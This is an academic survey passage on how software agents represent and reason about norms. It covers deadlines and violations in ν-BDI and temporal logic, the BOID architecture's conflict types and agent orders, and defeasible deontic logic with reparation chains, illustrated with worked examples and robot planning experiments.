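N-2APL and ν-BDI treat repeated breaches of a prohibition differently. In N-2APL, an agent incurs one sanction for missing an obligation's deadline, but a new sanction each time it breaks a prohibition. For example, if a conference forbids papers longer than eight pages, it can reject every overlong paper the agent submits. ν-BDI stops checking a prohibition after the first violation, so a plan with two evacuations into area 2 counts as one violation if the area stays unsafe throughout. Counting only the first violation is adequate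 if that violation does all the harm, but if each breach does further harm, an agent that has already broken the prohibition has no reason to stop.

A violation may also activate a repair norm, such as a duty to pay a fine. Governatori treats a violation as compensated if the agent fulfils every resulting duty or compensates for any it violates. This definition is recursive, so someone who fails to pay a fine can still make amends by paying a surcharge. Under a stricter, non-recursive version, only paying the original fine compensates for the violation.

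### Expressing the states in temporal logic

Panagiotidi expresses these states in linear temporal logic, which describes what holds along a sequence of steps. G p means p holds at every step from now on, and F p means p holds at some step from now on. F≤t p means p holds at some step within t steps. p U q means q eventually holds and p holds until then.

In this thesis, a norm consists of a role, an activation condition A, a maintenance condition M, a discharge condition D, a repair condition R and a time limit t for the repair. One example forbids drivers to cross a red light and requires those who do to pay a fine of 100 within 50 steps. Here A is driving, M is not having crossed a red light, D is no longer driving and R is having paid the fine. Leaving out the substitutions, the agent satisfies the norm if one of these formulas is true:

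- **G ¬A.** The agent never drives.
- **¬A U (A ∧ (M U D)).** It drives, and crosses no red light before it stops driving.
- **¬A U (A ∧ (M U (¬M ∧ F≤t R))).** It crosses a red light but pays the fine in time.

If none of them is true, the instance has failed. These formulas apply to a complete sequence of steps, so Panagiotidi adds rules that a monitor can apply at each step. For example, an active instance becomes violated when M stops holding.

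In this version a violated instance cannot become active again, which Panagiotidi attributes to the limits of the logic. A driver who crosses a second red light before paying for the first therefore commits no further violation of that instance. A later chapter drops the single formula and uses the step-by-step rules instead. Under those rules, an instance is violated whenever it is active and M does not hold. It recovers when M holds again, so it can be violated several times.

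The later version also turns the fine into a separate repair norm. Its activation condition is viol(n) ∧ ¬prev_viol(n), which is true when norm n is violated now but was not at the previous step. Without the second part, a violation lasting ten steps would activate the repair norm ten times. A repair norm can have its own repair norm, but the last norm in the chain has a maintenance condition that is always true, so the agent cannot violate it.

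Achievement and maintenance obligations also behave differently in temporal logic. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) suggests the operator F ("eventually") for achievement obligations and G ("always") for maintenance obligations. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that nobody can be obliged both to do something and to do its opposite. Panagiotidi proves that this axiom holds for maintenance obligations but not for achievement obligations. For example, nobody can keep a window both open and shut all day, but someone can open it at one time and shut it at another.

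### Hard cases

Suppose two separate orders each oblige an agent to pay the same supplier $50. If neither the duty nor its expiration condition mentions the order, ν-BDI treats the second duty as a duplicate and creates only one. Ignoring duplicates is usually harmless for bans, since an area that is unsafe for two reasons needs only one ban, but the designer must distinguish separate debts, for example with an order number.

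Repeating duties cause a related problem. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) presents a logic in which an agent cannot have two obligations with different deadlines under the same norm at the same time. For example, a tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent while May's deadline is still ahead. Representing only the current duty is a handicap for an agent that has to budget for several months. ν-BDI can represent both duties at once if the month is a variable in the norm.

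An agent may also do what a duty requires before the duty arises. Governatori calls a duty "preemptive" if early performance counts. Australian law, for instance, requires people to report some movements of cash in advance. The duty to acknowledge a complaint is non-preemptive, because a company cannot acknowledge a complaint it has not yet received. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) combines this distinction with a second one, whether a duty survives its violation, which gives four operators for achievement obligations.

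In ν-BDI, whether an earlier action can satisfy a norm depends on how the designer words it. If the norm requires the passenger to have a ticket, one bought before the norm became active will do, because the agent checks whether the required state holds after activation. If the norm requires the passenger to buy a ticket, only a purchase after activation counts. No duty arises if the expiration condition already holds when the activation condition becomes true.

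The hardest case is a deadline that never comes. The obligation to send services to area 1 expires only when the area is secure. If the agent sends nobody and no one else secures the area, the obligation stays active forever and the agent never violates it, even though the norm exists to prevent this outcome. The same gap exists in the work of Akaichi and colleagues, where an obligation without a deadline never expires and nobody can violate it. Their hospital example includes such an obligation, to give the patient a treatment plan after the laboratory results are ready.

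*Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) avoids the gap by judging a finished sequence of steps. Once something triggers an achievement obligation, the required state must occur at that point or later, and by the deadline. If it never occurs, the obligation is violated, even if the deadline never arrived. This works for auditing a completed process, but an agent that is still running cannot know that the required state will never occur.

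Panagiotidi's formulas have the opposite problem. Because p U q requires q to happen eventually, a driver who obeys every red light but is still driving at the end of the sequence has not satisfied the norm. Panagiotidi acknowledges that some real norms may never reach a discharge point. For a continuing ban, a designer can avoid this problem by checking only whether the agent has broken the ban so far. A duty to act needs a deadline that will arrive even if the agent does nothing.

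## What happens when obligations clash with beliefs, intentions and desires?

An obligation in force can still conflict with the agent's beliefs, intentions and desires. The passenger may believe that the ticket machine is broken, may have committed the money to something else, or may just want to keep it. BOID (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires) is an architecture for settling such conflicts. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, designed it for an agent with more input than it can act on. Such an agent's main problem is deciding which desires and obligations to pursue, rather than how to fulfil them.

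Each attitude has its own component with conditional rules of the form a ↪ b. In the obligation component, a rule means that b is obligatory if a holds, unless something contradicts b. The intention component holds prior intentions, which are commitments from earlier rounds of deliberation. The agent starts from its observations and applies rules from all four components until it has a consistent set of conclusions to which no rule can add anything. This set is called an extension. A planner turns the extension into actions, the agent updates its components, and the cycle repeats.

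Feedback loops connect the components. Whenever a rule adds a conclusion, the enlarged set goes back through the belief component and then the others, because the new conclusion may trigger more rules. For instance, an obligation to help the neighbours may trigger an obligation to tell them that help is coming. This lets the agent work out an action's consequences before committing to it.

### Fifteen types of conflict

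Broersen and colleagues classify a conflict by which of four components contribute to it: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. There are fifteen possible combinations, four within a single component and eleven between components.

| Components involved | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | Obligations: the agent must be honest and must be polite, but the honest answer is rude |
| Two | 6 | Obligation and desire: the agent wants to smoke in an office where smoking is forbidden |
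| Three | 4 | Belief, obligation and intention: the agent intends to smoke, must smoke only in a smoking area, and believes that it is not in one |
| Four | 1 | All: a trip to a conference, worked through below |

In the three-component example, any two of the attitudes are compatible. The agent could smoke and obey the rule if it were in a smoking area, and it could obey the rule where it is now by not smoking. A program that compared attitudes only in pairs would therefore miss the conflict.

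### Why 24 orders become six

BOID resolves conflicts with a fixed order of its four components. Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues keep only the six that start with beliefs.

The argument for putting beliefs before desires comes from the logician Richmond Thomason. Suppose an agent wants a long vacation but believes that it cannot get time off work and that without time off there will be no vacation. If beliefs come first, the agent concludes that there will be no vacation, which blocks the desire. If the desire comes first, the agent adopts a vacation as its goal while still believing that it cannot get time off, which Thomason calls wishful thinking. The same argument applies to obligations and intentions. For example, an agent whose car has broken down cannot carry out its plan to drive to its mother-in-law's.

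A belief and a desire can also appear to conflict when they do not. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, give the example of an agent that believes a fence is white and wants it to be green. The belief is about the present and the desire is about the future, so the agent can paint the fence. BOID's rules do not mention time unless the designer includes it. If the rules leave time out, giving beliefs priority over desires would block every desire to change something.

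The six remaining orders define six agent types, named by their initials. All six are "realistic" because beliefs come first.

| Order | Obligations and desires | Place of intentions |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Social: obligations first | Ahead of both |
| BIDO | Selfish: desires first | Ahead of both |
| BOID | Social: obligations first | Between the two |
| BDIO | Selfish: desires first | Between the two |
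| BODI | Social: obligations first | Behind both |
| BDOI | Selfish: desires first | Behind both |

Broersen and colleagues call an agent "stable" if its intentions take priority over both obligations and desires, and "open-minded" if its intentions come last. They favour stability as the normal case, since the purpose of intentions is to avoid reopening every decision. If a stable agent intends to go to the cinema and then becomes obliged to visit its mother, it still goes to the cinema unless it reconsiders. Even a social agent can therefore break an obligation because of an earlier plan.

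### How the agent builds an extension

The order of components takes effect through a priority function, written ρ, which gives each rule a number. In the 2001 version, the rule with the lowest number goes first. For a BIOD agent, every belief rule has a lower number than every intention rule, every intention rule has a lower number than every obligation rule, and desire rules have the highest numbers. If W is the set of observations, which no rule can override, the procedure is as follows:

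1. Start with E₀ = W.
2. Find the applicable rules. A rule a ↪ b is applicable to the current set E if a is in E, ¬b is not in E, and b is not in E.
3. Apply the applicable rule with the lowest number. The new set is Eᵢ₊₁ = Th(Eᵢ ∪ {b}), where Th adds everything that follows logically.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when no rule is applicable.

The 2001 definition omits the last condition in step 2, that b is not already in E. Without this condition, a rule that has just fired remains applicable, because its condition is still true and nothing contradicts its conclusion. It also still has the lowest number, so the agent applies it again forever.

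Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, include the missing condition and call rules that meet it "strictly applicable". They also reverse the numbering, so the highest number goes first. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, again omit the condition when they define a successor called BOID*. Their definition lets several rules share a rank and keeps only the largest resulting sets, which prevents a stall among rules of equal rank. But a belief rule that has fired still blocks every intention ranked below it, so their definition needs the condition too.

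### A conference trip, worked through

In the four-component example, an agent intends to go to a conference and must not spend too much on it. It can afford either an expensive flight with a cheap hotel or a cheap flight with a better hotel. It wants the better hotel, but a secretary has already booked the expensive flight.

The rules that Broersen and colleagues print for this example do not produce the results they report. One of their belief rules implies that an agent with an expensive ticket can avoid overspending by *not* staying in a cheap hotel. A BIOD agent and a BIDO agent then reach the same extension, with the expensive flight, the better hotel and no overspending. The following repaired rules express what the example describes:

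| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| B1 | ⊤ ↪ expensive ticket |
| B2 | expensive ticket ∧ ¬cheap hotel ↪ too much money |
| B3 | expensive ticket ∧ ¬too much money ↪ cheap hotel |
| I1 | ⊤ ↪ conference |
| O1 | conference ↪ ¬too much money |
| D1 | ⊤ ↪ ¬cheap hotel |

The symbol ⊤ means that a rule has no condition. The two agents apply the same first two rules and then diverge.

| Step | BIOD agent | BIDO agent |
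|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1: the ticket is expensive | B1: the ticket is expensive |
| 2 | I1: go to the conference | I1: go to the conference |
| 3 | O1: do not spend too much | D1: no cheap hotel |
| 4 | B3: take a cheap hotel | B2: this costs too much |
| 5 | D1 contradicts step 4 and cannot fire | O1 contradicts step 4 and cannot fire |

The social agent takes the cheap hotel, and the selfish agent takes the better one and overspends. Broersen and colleagues report the same hotel choices, although their extension for the selfish agent contains nothing about overspending. Step 4 depends on the feedback loop. Without the loop, the social agent would go straight from its obligation to its desire and end up with the better hotel and no overspending, a combination its beliefs rule out.

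The same rules expose a weakness in the agent types. A BODI agent is social by definition, since obligations come before desires. But O1 applies only once the agent has concluded that it is going to the conference, and in a BODI agent this intention comes last. By then the agent has used D1 to rule out a cheap hotel and B2 to conclude that the trip costs too much, and O1 can no longer fire. The agent breaks its obligation because it wants a better hotel, even though it is classed as social. The order of components determines which applicable rule fires first, so an obligation can lose to a lower-ranked desire if the obligation's condition becomes true too late.

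An extension also omits some information that the agent might need, because an obligation that loses a conflict never enters it. The selfish agent's final set includes the fact that it is spending too much, but not its obligation to avoid this. *Preferences of Agents in Defeasible Logic* (Dastani, Governatori and colleagues) distinguishes conflicts from violations by labelling each conclusion as a belief, desire, intention or obligation, so that an agent can act against an obligation it still has.

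An extension also does not separate goals from side effects. "Too much money" goes to the planner along with "conference", although the agent wants only the conference. In 2005 Broersen and colleagues proposed a remedy in which only the belief component, of the four, may include its input in its output. In their example, an agent that wants to go to the dentist and believes that the visit will hurt then expects pain without desiring it.

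### Al, Bob and Chris

The procedure produces a single extension only if every rule has a different rank. Dastani and van der Torre describe an agent that believes it is in a non-smoking area, intends to smoke, and also intends not to smoke in non-smoking areas. If the second intention ranks higher, the procedure produces one extension, in which the agent does not smoke. If both have the same rank, the procedure branches into two extensions, one with smoking and one without.

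The full architecture therefore adds a component that ranks the extensions and sends the best one to the planner. If the planner cannot find a feasible plan, it receives the next best extension. The chosen extension supplies the prior intentions for the next round.

Broersen and colleagues justify building whole extensions with the full version of the case of Al, the agent that must tell Bob if it does not intend to do his task. Al also owes Chris a task and cannot do both. Many conflict-resolution methods find the smallest set of items that clash, here the two tasks, and drop one. The duty to tell Bob is outside this set, but it should affect which task Al drops.

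In BOID, Al would have four obligation rules: do Bob's task, do Chris's task, tell Bob if his task is not going to be done, and tell Chris in the same circumstances. Al would also believe that doing either task rules out the other. If the obligations have equal rank, the procedure gives two extensions:

- Al does Bob's task, drops Chris's and tells Chris.
- Al does Chris's task, drops Bob's and tells Bob.

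If Al believes it cannot reach Bob, the second extension no longer includes telling him. Al would then break two duties under the second extension and still one under the first. Al can see this difference before committing to either task.

BOID does not specify how Al should use this information. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to choose an extension, such as picking one at random, preferring the one with more beliefs or more desires, or preferring the one that overlaps most with the others. None of these methods counts broken obligations. Broersen and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods have drawbacks and leave the choice for further research, including the possibility of attaching gains and losses to rules.

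Dignum and colleagues, who devised the case, give Al more options and a clearer way to choose between them. Al considers eight combinations, including doing Bob's task without telling Chris, and doing neither task and telling nobody. BOID does not generate these options because it applies every rule that nothing contradicts. A BOID agent breaks an obligation only if another conclusion rules it out, so it would never just choose not to tell anyone.

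Dignum and colleagues then rank the individual obligations. Bob is Al's boss and Chris is a co-worker, so Al does Bob's task and tells Chris. But suppose Chris is under severe personal stress, and the organisation has a norm of keeping commitments to people under such stress. If nothing ranks this norm against Bob's seniority, a socially responsible Al may choose either task. Dignum and colleagues attribute the choice to Al's "personality", its own ranking of norms that society leaves unranked.

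### A programming language and a successor

*Programming BOID Agents* (2004) turned the architecture into a programming language. The language has separate instructions for observing, generating goals, selecting goals, planning and acting, which a programmer can combine in different ways instead of using one fixed loop. It also treats planning as a form of conflict resolution, since two plans can be incompatible even when their goals are compatible, for example if both plans need the same resource.

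Rules in this language can refer explicitly to attitudes, so an obligation can depend on the agent *not* having a certain desire. The order in which rules fire can then cause a problem. A rule may fire because the desire is absent, and a later rule may add that desire to the same extension. The first rule's conclusion remains, although its condition is no longer true.

BOID* deals with a form of wishful thinking that putting beliefs first does not prevent. In another of Thomason's examples, an agent wants decaf and believes it can have decaf only if some is available. BOID represents this belief as the rule "have decaf ↪ decaf available". The desire for decaf makes the rule's condition true, so the agent concludes that decaf is available. Putting beliefs first cannot block this conclusion because the agent has no belief that decaf is unavailable.

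Pandžić and colleagues trace the error to the direction of the rules. An ordinary BOID rule runs from a condition to a conclusion. BOID* adds abductive rules, which run from a purpose to what it requires. For example, in order to have decaf, decaf must be available. Desires and obligations use only abductive rules, while beliefs and intentions can use both kinds. The agent reasons from its desire to the requirement and forms a conditional intention to have decaf if it is available. If it believes there is none, it intends not to have decaf.

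BOID* also divides deliberation into two parts. Goal generation works forward from observations, using beliefs and existing intentions. Goal deliberation works backward from purposes, and its results add new intentions or weaken old ones. In the main example, an agent on its way to meet a friend for lunch, as promised, comes across a drowning child. It compares two chains of reasons:

- In order not to break promises, it ought to meet the friend.
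- In order to save a life, it ought to help the child.

The priority function ranks saving a life above keeping promises, so only the second chain succeeds. The agent adopts the intention to help if a child is drowning, and the priority of its intention to meet the friend falls to zero.

The original BOID could reach the same decision if the designer gave the obligation to help a higher priority than the obligation to meet the friend. Pandžić and colleagues object that this would leave the reason for the priority implicit. BOID* attaches the priority to the purposes, so the agent's reasoning includes the reason helping comes first. But the designer still has to rank life above promises. Pandžić and colleagues support the design with worked examples and leave implementations for future work.

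### Is one fixed order too coarse?

A sensible agent should keep serious duties and sometimes break trivial ones. Suppose it has a duty to rescue people in danger and a duty to return library books on time. A social BOID agent returns the book on time even if it badly wants to finish the last chapter. A selfish one finishes the chapter, but it may also let someone drown because it wants to stay dry. None of the six orders gives the right result in both cases, because each treats all obligations alike. A year before BOID appeared, Dignum and colleagues criticised utility-maximising agents for having fixed social attitudes. They said such agents could not become selfish after being cheated or treat different partners differently.

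Dastani and van der Torre accept that an agent may rank some obligations above its desires and others below them. They reply that a designer could divide the components, for example by putting rescue in a "grave obligations" component, library books in a "trivial obligations" component, and desires between the two. The procedure needs no changes, because the priority function can already give any number to any rule. They do not develop the idea, though, and it removes much of the appeal of agent types. They present types as a way to specify behaviour in situations that a designer cannot foresee, but dividing the components requires the designer to sort the duties in advance. Giving every rule its own component would result in rule-by-rule priorities, the approach of the logics in the next section.

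Ranking obligations and desires by priority, however finely, does not let an agent add up several considerations against one. A higher-ranked obligation blocks every conflicting desire ranked below it, even when there are many such desires and the obligation matters little by comparison. If an agent should break a small duty when enough other things depend on doing so, it needs some measure of how much each consideration matters.

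Another option is to rank the agent's attitudes only partially. Dastani and van der Torre describe someone who has a debt to settle, intends to attend a conference and wants a holiday, but can afford only one of the three. He sometimes pays the debt and sometimes chooses the conference. He ranks both above the holiday but neither above the other. Realistic agents can have thirteen such partial orders, in addition to the six complete ones. If the designer leaves obligations and desires unranked, the agent can keep the duty to rescue and break the duty to return the book, because the procedure constructs an extension for each choice.

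This allows the right behaviour but does not guarantee it. The component that selects an extension has to rank a rescue above a library book, and none of the selection methods that Broersen and colleagues list can do that. The number of extensions also grows quickly. Ten unrelated conflicts, each with two possible outcomes, would produce 1,024 extensions to compare.

Dastani and colleagues also propose graded agent types, in which an obligation overrides a desire only if it is among the first few in a list of fallback duties, such as "pay on time, or else pay with interest". The grade measures how far the agent has fallen back from its original duty, not how serious that duty is. For example, returning a library book late and failing to rescue someone can both violate the first duty in their respective lists.

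The objection therefore shows that the six agent types are not a complete account of how an agent should treat its obligations. It does not defeat the procedure for building extensions, which works with any ranking the designer supplies. In later work on BOID, Pandžić and colleagues also find that an agent type alone is not enough. For the drowning-child example, they keep a type that ranks obligations and intentions equally, both above desires, but they need an extra priority between two obligations to get the right answer. They plan to replace fixed priorities with rules about priorities, which could put obligations above desires in some situations and not in others.

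## How can rules with exceptions govern an agent's goals?

BOID ranks kinds of attitude and applies that ranking to every rule of a kind, whereas defeasible logic ranks individual rules, and only where two of them would contradict each other. Defeasible logic suits statements that normally hold but have exceptions, as most laws do. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo used it to rebuild BOID's agent types, and researchers encode legislation in a version with obligations and permissions, called defeasible deontic logic.

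### How a conclusion survives attack

A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation.

| Element | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | a | Today is a working day |
| Strict rule | a → b | Whoever is in Madrid is in Spain |
| Defeasible rule | a ⇒ b | On working days the 8:10 train runs |
| Defeater | a ⇝ b | If the staff have threatened to strike, the train may not run |
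| Superiority | r > s | The holiday timetable overrides the normal one |

A strict rule has no exceptions, while a defeasible rule holds unless something defeats it. A defeater can only block a conclusion. For example, the threat of a strike is a reason to stop relying on the train, but it doesn't prove that the train is cancelled.

To prove a conclusion q from defeasible rules, the agent has to do three things:

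1. Find a rule for q whose conditions it has already proved.
2. Collect every rule for the opposite, ¬q.
3. Show that each of these rules either has a condition that fails or loses to some applicable rule for q.

The rule that beats an attacker need not be the one found in step 1, so different rules for q can beat different attackers. If any attacker is left unbeaten, q is unproved, but this does not prove ¬q, which has to pass the same test. The procedure gives a single set of conclusions, whereas BOID can give several. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) prove in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* that this set never makes the same thing both obligatory and forbidden if the facts are consistent and the superiority relation has no cycles.

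Defeaters are useful for expressing permissions. Suppose a norm forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign allows them. If the designer writes the exception as a stronger obligation, every driver who reaches the sign must make a U-turn. A defeater only lifts the ban. A permissive rule, written ⇒_P, lifts the ban and also lets the agent prove that it has permission, which Governatori and colleagues call a strong permission. A weak permission exists wherever the agent cannot prove a prohibition.

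### Beliefs, intentions and obligations in one theory

Governatori and Rotolo (2007), in *BIO Logical Agents*, label each rule as a belief, intention or obligation rule, and the label determines what kind of conclusion the rule gives. If a holds, the rule a ⇒_INT b gives the agent the intention to do b, a ⇒_OBL b gives it the obligation to do b, and a belief rule adds b to its beliefs.

Two relations connect the labels. The first, conversion, lets a rule of one kind yield a conclusion of another. An agent that intends to go to Madrid, and believes that going to Madrid means going to Spain, can derive an intention to go to Spain. In this system, as *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) restates it, only belief rules convert, so an agent's wishes and duties cannot change its beliefs.

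An agent can use a belief rule to derive a conclusion in another mode, such as desire, only if every condition of the rule holds in that mode. In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015) give the example of Alice, who usually brings chocolates when she visits John. Her desire to visit him therefore yields a desire to bring a box. If the rule also required the shop to be open, Alice would have to desire that too, because believing it was open would not be enough.

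Conversion can also make an agent desire side effects. In Broersen and colleagues' dentist example, the agent would desire the pain as well as the visit, unless a stronger rule blocked the conversion. Governatori and colleagues say that superiority and conflict relations can keep side effects out of an agent's intentions, but they accept that the dentist's patient intends some pain.

The second relation is conflict. Conflict(X, Y) means that conclusions of kind X prevail over contrary conclusions of kind Y. Different choices of this relation reproduce the agent types:

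| Relation | Result |
|---|---|
| Conflict(BEL, INT) | A realistic agent, which forms no intention that its beliefs rule out |
| Conflict(OBL, INT) | A social agent, which forms no intention that its obligations rule out |
| Conflict(INT, OBL) | A deviant agent, whose intentions defeat contrary obligations |

The designer can also leave obligations and intentions unconnected. The agent can then have both an obligation to do something and an intention not to do it, which gives it a record of the violation it is planning.

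### Duties that follow a violation

Logicians call a repair norm, which takes effect when another norm is violated, a contrary-to-duty obligation. It is easy to confuse with an exception. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) illustrates the difference with a rule against putting a fence around your house. If you have a dog, you must have a fence, and this duty overrides the ban. If you have no dog and put up a fence anyway, you have violated the ban, which remains in force, and you must now also make the fence white.

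Defeasible deontic logic expresses the second duty with a reparation chain. The chain a ⊗ b means "do a; failing that, b". The fence needs two rules, with the second superior to the first:

- ⇒_O ¬fence ⊗ white fence
- dog ⇒_O fence

A later item in a chain becomes obligatory only if the agent can prove that every earlier item is obligatory and unfulfilled. A dog owner is not obliged to do without a fence, so the chain stops at its first item and the owner can paint the fence any colour.

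A designer could instead write a separate rule for each stage, but that would change whether someone counts as having complied. Governatori and colleagues consider a contract that requires payment within seven days, failing that payment with 5% interest, and failing that payment with 10% interest. A customer who ends up paying the 10% has broken two of the three rules if they are separate, but has complied with the contract if they form a single chain, though to a lower degree than by paying on time. They argue that the chain matches the legal view of such a customer.

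### A debt, worked by hand

Consider an agent that manages a small company's money. It has received an invoice, and a supplier is holding a sale of stock that the company would like. The agent is social and has four rules:

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| o1 | invoice ⇒_O pay on time ⊗ pay with interest |
| p1 | insolvent ⇒_P ¬pay on time |
| b1 | pay on time ⇒ ¬buy stock |
| i1 | sale ⇒_INT buy stock |

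Rule p1 is superior to o1. The facts are the invoice and the sale.

1. **Must it pay on time?** Rule o1 applies. Its only attacker is p1, which fails because the company is not insolvent. The agent must pay on time.
2. **May it buy stock?** The condition of b1 now holds as an obligation, so b1 converts, and the agent must not buy stock. Rule i1 points the other way, but in a social agent an intention cannot defeat an obligation.
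3. **Does it intend to buy stock?** Rule i1 applies, but the converted b1 attacks it and nothing beats b1. The agent forms no such intention.

A deviant agent would recognise the duty to pay on time and buy the stock anyway.

The result depends on which way the designer writes b1, because rules in this logic work in only one direction. If b1 is "buy stock ⇒ ¬pay on time", nothing attacks i1, so the social agent would intend to buy the stock without intending the late payment it believes will follow.

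Other facts give other conclusions:

| Situation | Duty to pay on time | Duty to pay interest | Intends to buy stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and sale | Yes | No | No |
| The deadline has passed without payment | Yes, violated | Yes | No |
| The company is insolvent | No, it has permission not to | No | Yes |
| The company is insolvent, but the designer left out p1 > o1 | Not provable, and nor is the permission | No | Yes |

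The exemption for insolvency may waive more than its designer wanted. It removes the first duty, so the chain never reaches the second and the company owes no interest. The company can also spend its remaining money on stock. To waive only the interest, the designer should apply the permission to the second duty.

The first row assumes that an item counts as unfulfilled only once the facts record the failure. Governatori and colleagues use a looser definition, under which an item is unfulfilled if the facts do not include its performance. By that definition, an agent with seven days to pay a bill would already owe interest on the third day. A running agent therefore also needs to track deadlines, as ν-BDI does.

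### Four kinds of goal from one list

In BIO agents, intentions come from intention rules, and the designer has to write a separate set of rules for each attitude. Governatori and colleagues later derived all of an agent's goals from one kind of rule, which lists acceptable outcomes in order of preference. Alice's rule for a Saturday is to visit John, failing that to visit her parents, and failing that to watch a film at home. The logic uses this list to derive four attitudes:

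- A **desire** is any outcome on the list. Desires from different lists may contradict one another.
- A **goal** is the outcome she prefers most.
- An **intention** is the best outcome that her beliefs do not rule out.
- A **social intention** is the best outcome that neither her beliefs nor her obligations rule out.

| Situation | Goal | Intention | Social intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is at home | John | John | John |
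| John is away | John | Parents | Parents |
| John is confined to his home and the law bars visitors | John | John | Parents |
| John is away and a rule bars her from visiting her parents | John | Parents | Film |

If the law stops barring visitors, Alice's first choice is still on the list, so she doesn't have to generate a new goal. The two right-hand columns also show what she would do without the norms and what she would do if she followed them. Where the two differ, Governatori and colleagues let the agent or its designer decide whether to comply.

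### The cost of computing every conclusion

An agent's facts change constantly, so it may have to recompute its conclusions in every cycle. Governatori and colleagues prove that the time this takes is proportional to the size of the theory. They measure size as the number of rules plus the number of occurrences of literals (statements or their negations).

The algorithm is fast because the theory shrinks as it runs. Each time it proves a conclusion, it deletes that conclusion from the conditions of the remaining rules, discards rules whose conditions have failed and shortens the chains. Unlike BOID, it never has to explore alternatives, because a conflict that superiority does not settle yields no conclusion.

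The guarantee applies to rules without variables. A norm about any passenger, train and ticket has to be copied for every combination, so 100 of each produces a million rules before the fast algorithm starts.

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured how much time legal reasoning adds to a robot's planning. In a simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, and the centre cell is off limits. A superior rule overrides this ban when there is a green sign, and a reparation chain requires the cube to leave if it is in the centre illegally. Each legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds with a general logic-programming implementation, while the planner needed 12.5 seconds for each action, so the legal reasoning added almost no time.

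The researchers also added a rule during the run that required the cube to return to its starting cell, and they switched off the sign. This left the cube in the centre in 152 of 400 runs. In 114 of those runs, the chain's repair duty got it out by the next step.

### Who writes the rules and ranks them?

In all these examples a designer supplies both the rules and the superiority relation. Writing the rules alone takes a lot of work. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, cite reports that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day. Coders also disagree with each other. In an experiment the paper describes, three coders independently encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act, and only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a vocabulary, 26% to 53% matched.

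Horner and colleagues used language models to translate the Australian code on telephone complaints into rules. One fine-tuned version of GPT-4o produced 45 rules, and 36 of them fully matched rules in an expert encoding, which contained 52. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better. But the correct translation is uncertain, because only a court can interpret a law authoritatively, and courts interpret only the provisions that come before them.

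Their best prompt has the model write rules but not rank them. Under the code, a company must not close a complaint, but it may do so if the customer consents. If a designer encodes both rules without ranking them, they conflict when the customer consents, and the agent can prove neither the ban nor the permission. The omission does little harm here, because nothing then forbids closing the complaint.

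The lack of a ranking between conflicting rules matters more when both impose duties. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If neither rule ranks above the other, an ambulance has no duty to enter and no duty to stay out. Withholding judgment is reasonable for a program that advises a lawyer, who can look into the question. But an agent that has to act will follow whatever other intention it has, so the missing ranking in effect permits what it already intended to do.

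Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), prioritize norms by their scope and the order in which they are stated. An obligation stated after a broader prohibition becomes an exception to it. A prohibition that is narrower than an obligation becomes an exception whichever came first. The designer therefore doesn't have to rank the rules by hand, but a broad prohibition cancels any earlier obligation within its scope. For example, a new ban on phone calls in the carriage would cancel an earlier instruction to phone for help in an emergency.

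Even a ranked rule needs a physical interpretation before a robot can follow it. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs of their social agent under different readings of the ban on the centre cell. The agent complied in 97.8% of runs when the ban covered only the cube's centre and only while the cube was at rest, but in 65.5% when it covered any part of the cube anywhere along its path.

### Degrees of harm and uncertain facts

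Superiority determines which of two contradictory rules prevails, but not by how much. Like BOID's priorities, it also cannot let several small duties together outweigh a larger one. When Waldner and colleagues wanted a deviant robot that broke the law only for a large enough gain, they had to add a penalty to the planner, outside the logic, so that each violation had to bring the cube at least half a cell closer to its goal.

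The logic in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) gives each norm a weight, and the agent chooses the decision whose violations have the lowest total weight. Three violations of weight 2 are therefore worse than one of weight 5. When two duties contradict each other, both can remain in force, and the agent breaks the lighter one, so the ambulance would still have a reason to enter the park.

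This requires the designer to specify how serious each violation is, not just which rule wins. Decisions are also no longer guaranteed to be fast. Under certain conditions, finding the best decision reduces to weighted MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying the most valuable set of logical constraints, and no known algorithm solves that problem quickly in every case.

Defeasible logic also treats its facts as certain, but the robot has to infer the cube's position from camera images and predict where a push will send it. The social agent kept the whole cube out of illegal cells in 64.7% of runs, nearly six times as often as an agent that ignored the law. With perfect information about the cube, the same rules and planner achieved 93%, so most of the failures came from wrong facts. Errors also triggered the repair duty by mistake. In 68 of the 129 cases where the logic required moving the cube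 out of the centre, the cube was not there. Adding a safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%, but this was another correction made outside the logic.

In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, norms can depend on what the agent believes or considers possible. A designer could forbid any push that might, as far as the agent knows, send the cube into the centre. But the logic has no probabilities, so the norm would forbid a push with a 1% risk as well as one with a 60% risk.

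## How does an agent find and resolve conflicts between norms?

A superiority relation settles a conflict between two rules only if their conclusions explicitly contradict each other. Norms can also clash when they concern different actions, or when they cover ranges of values that only partly overlap. In these cases, the agent has to find the conflict before it can resolve it.

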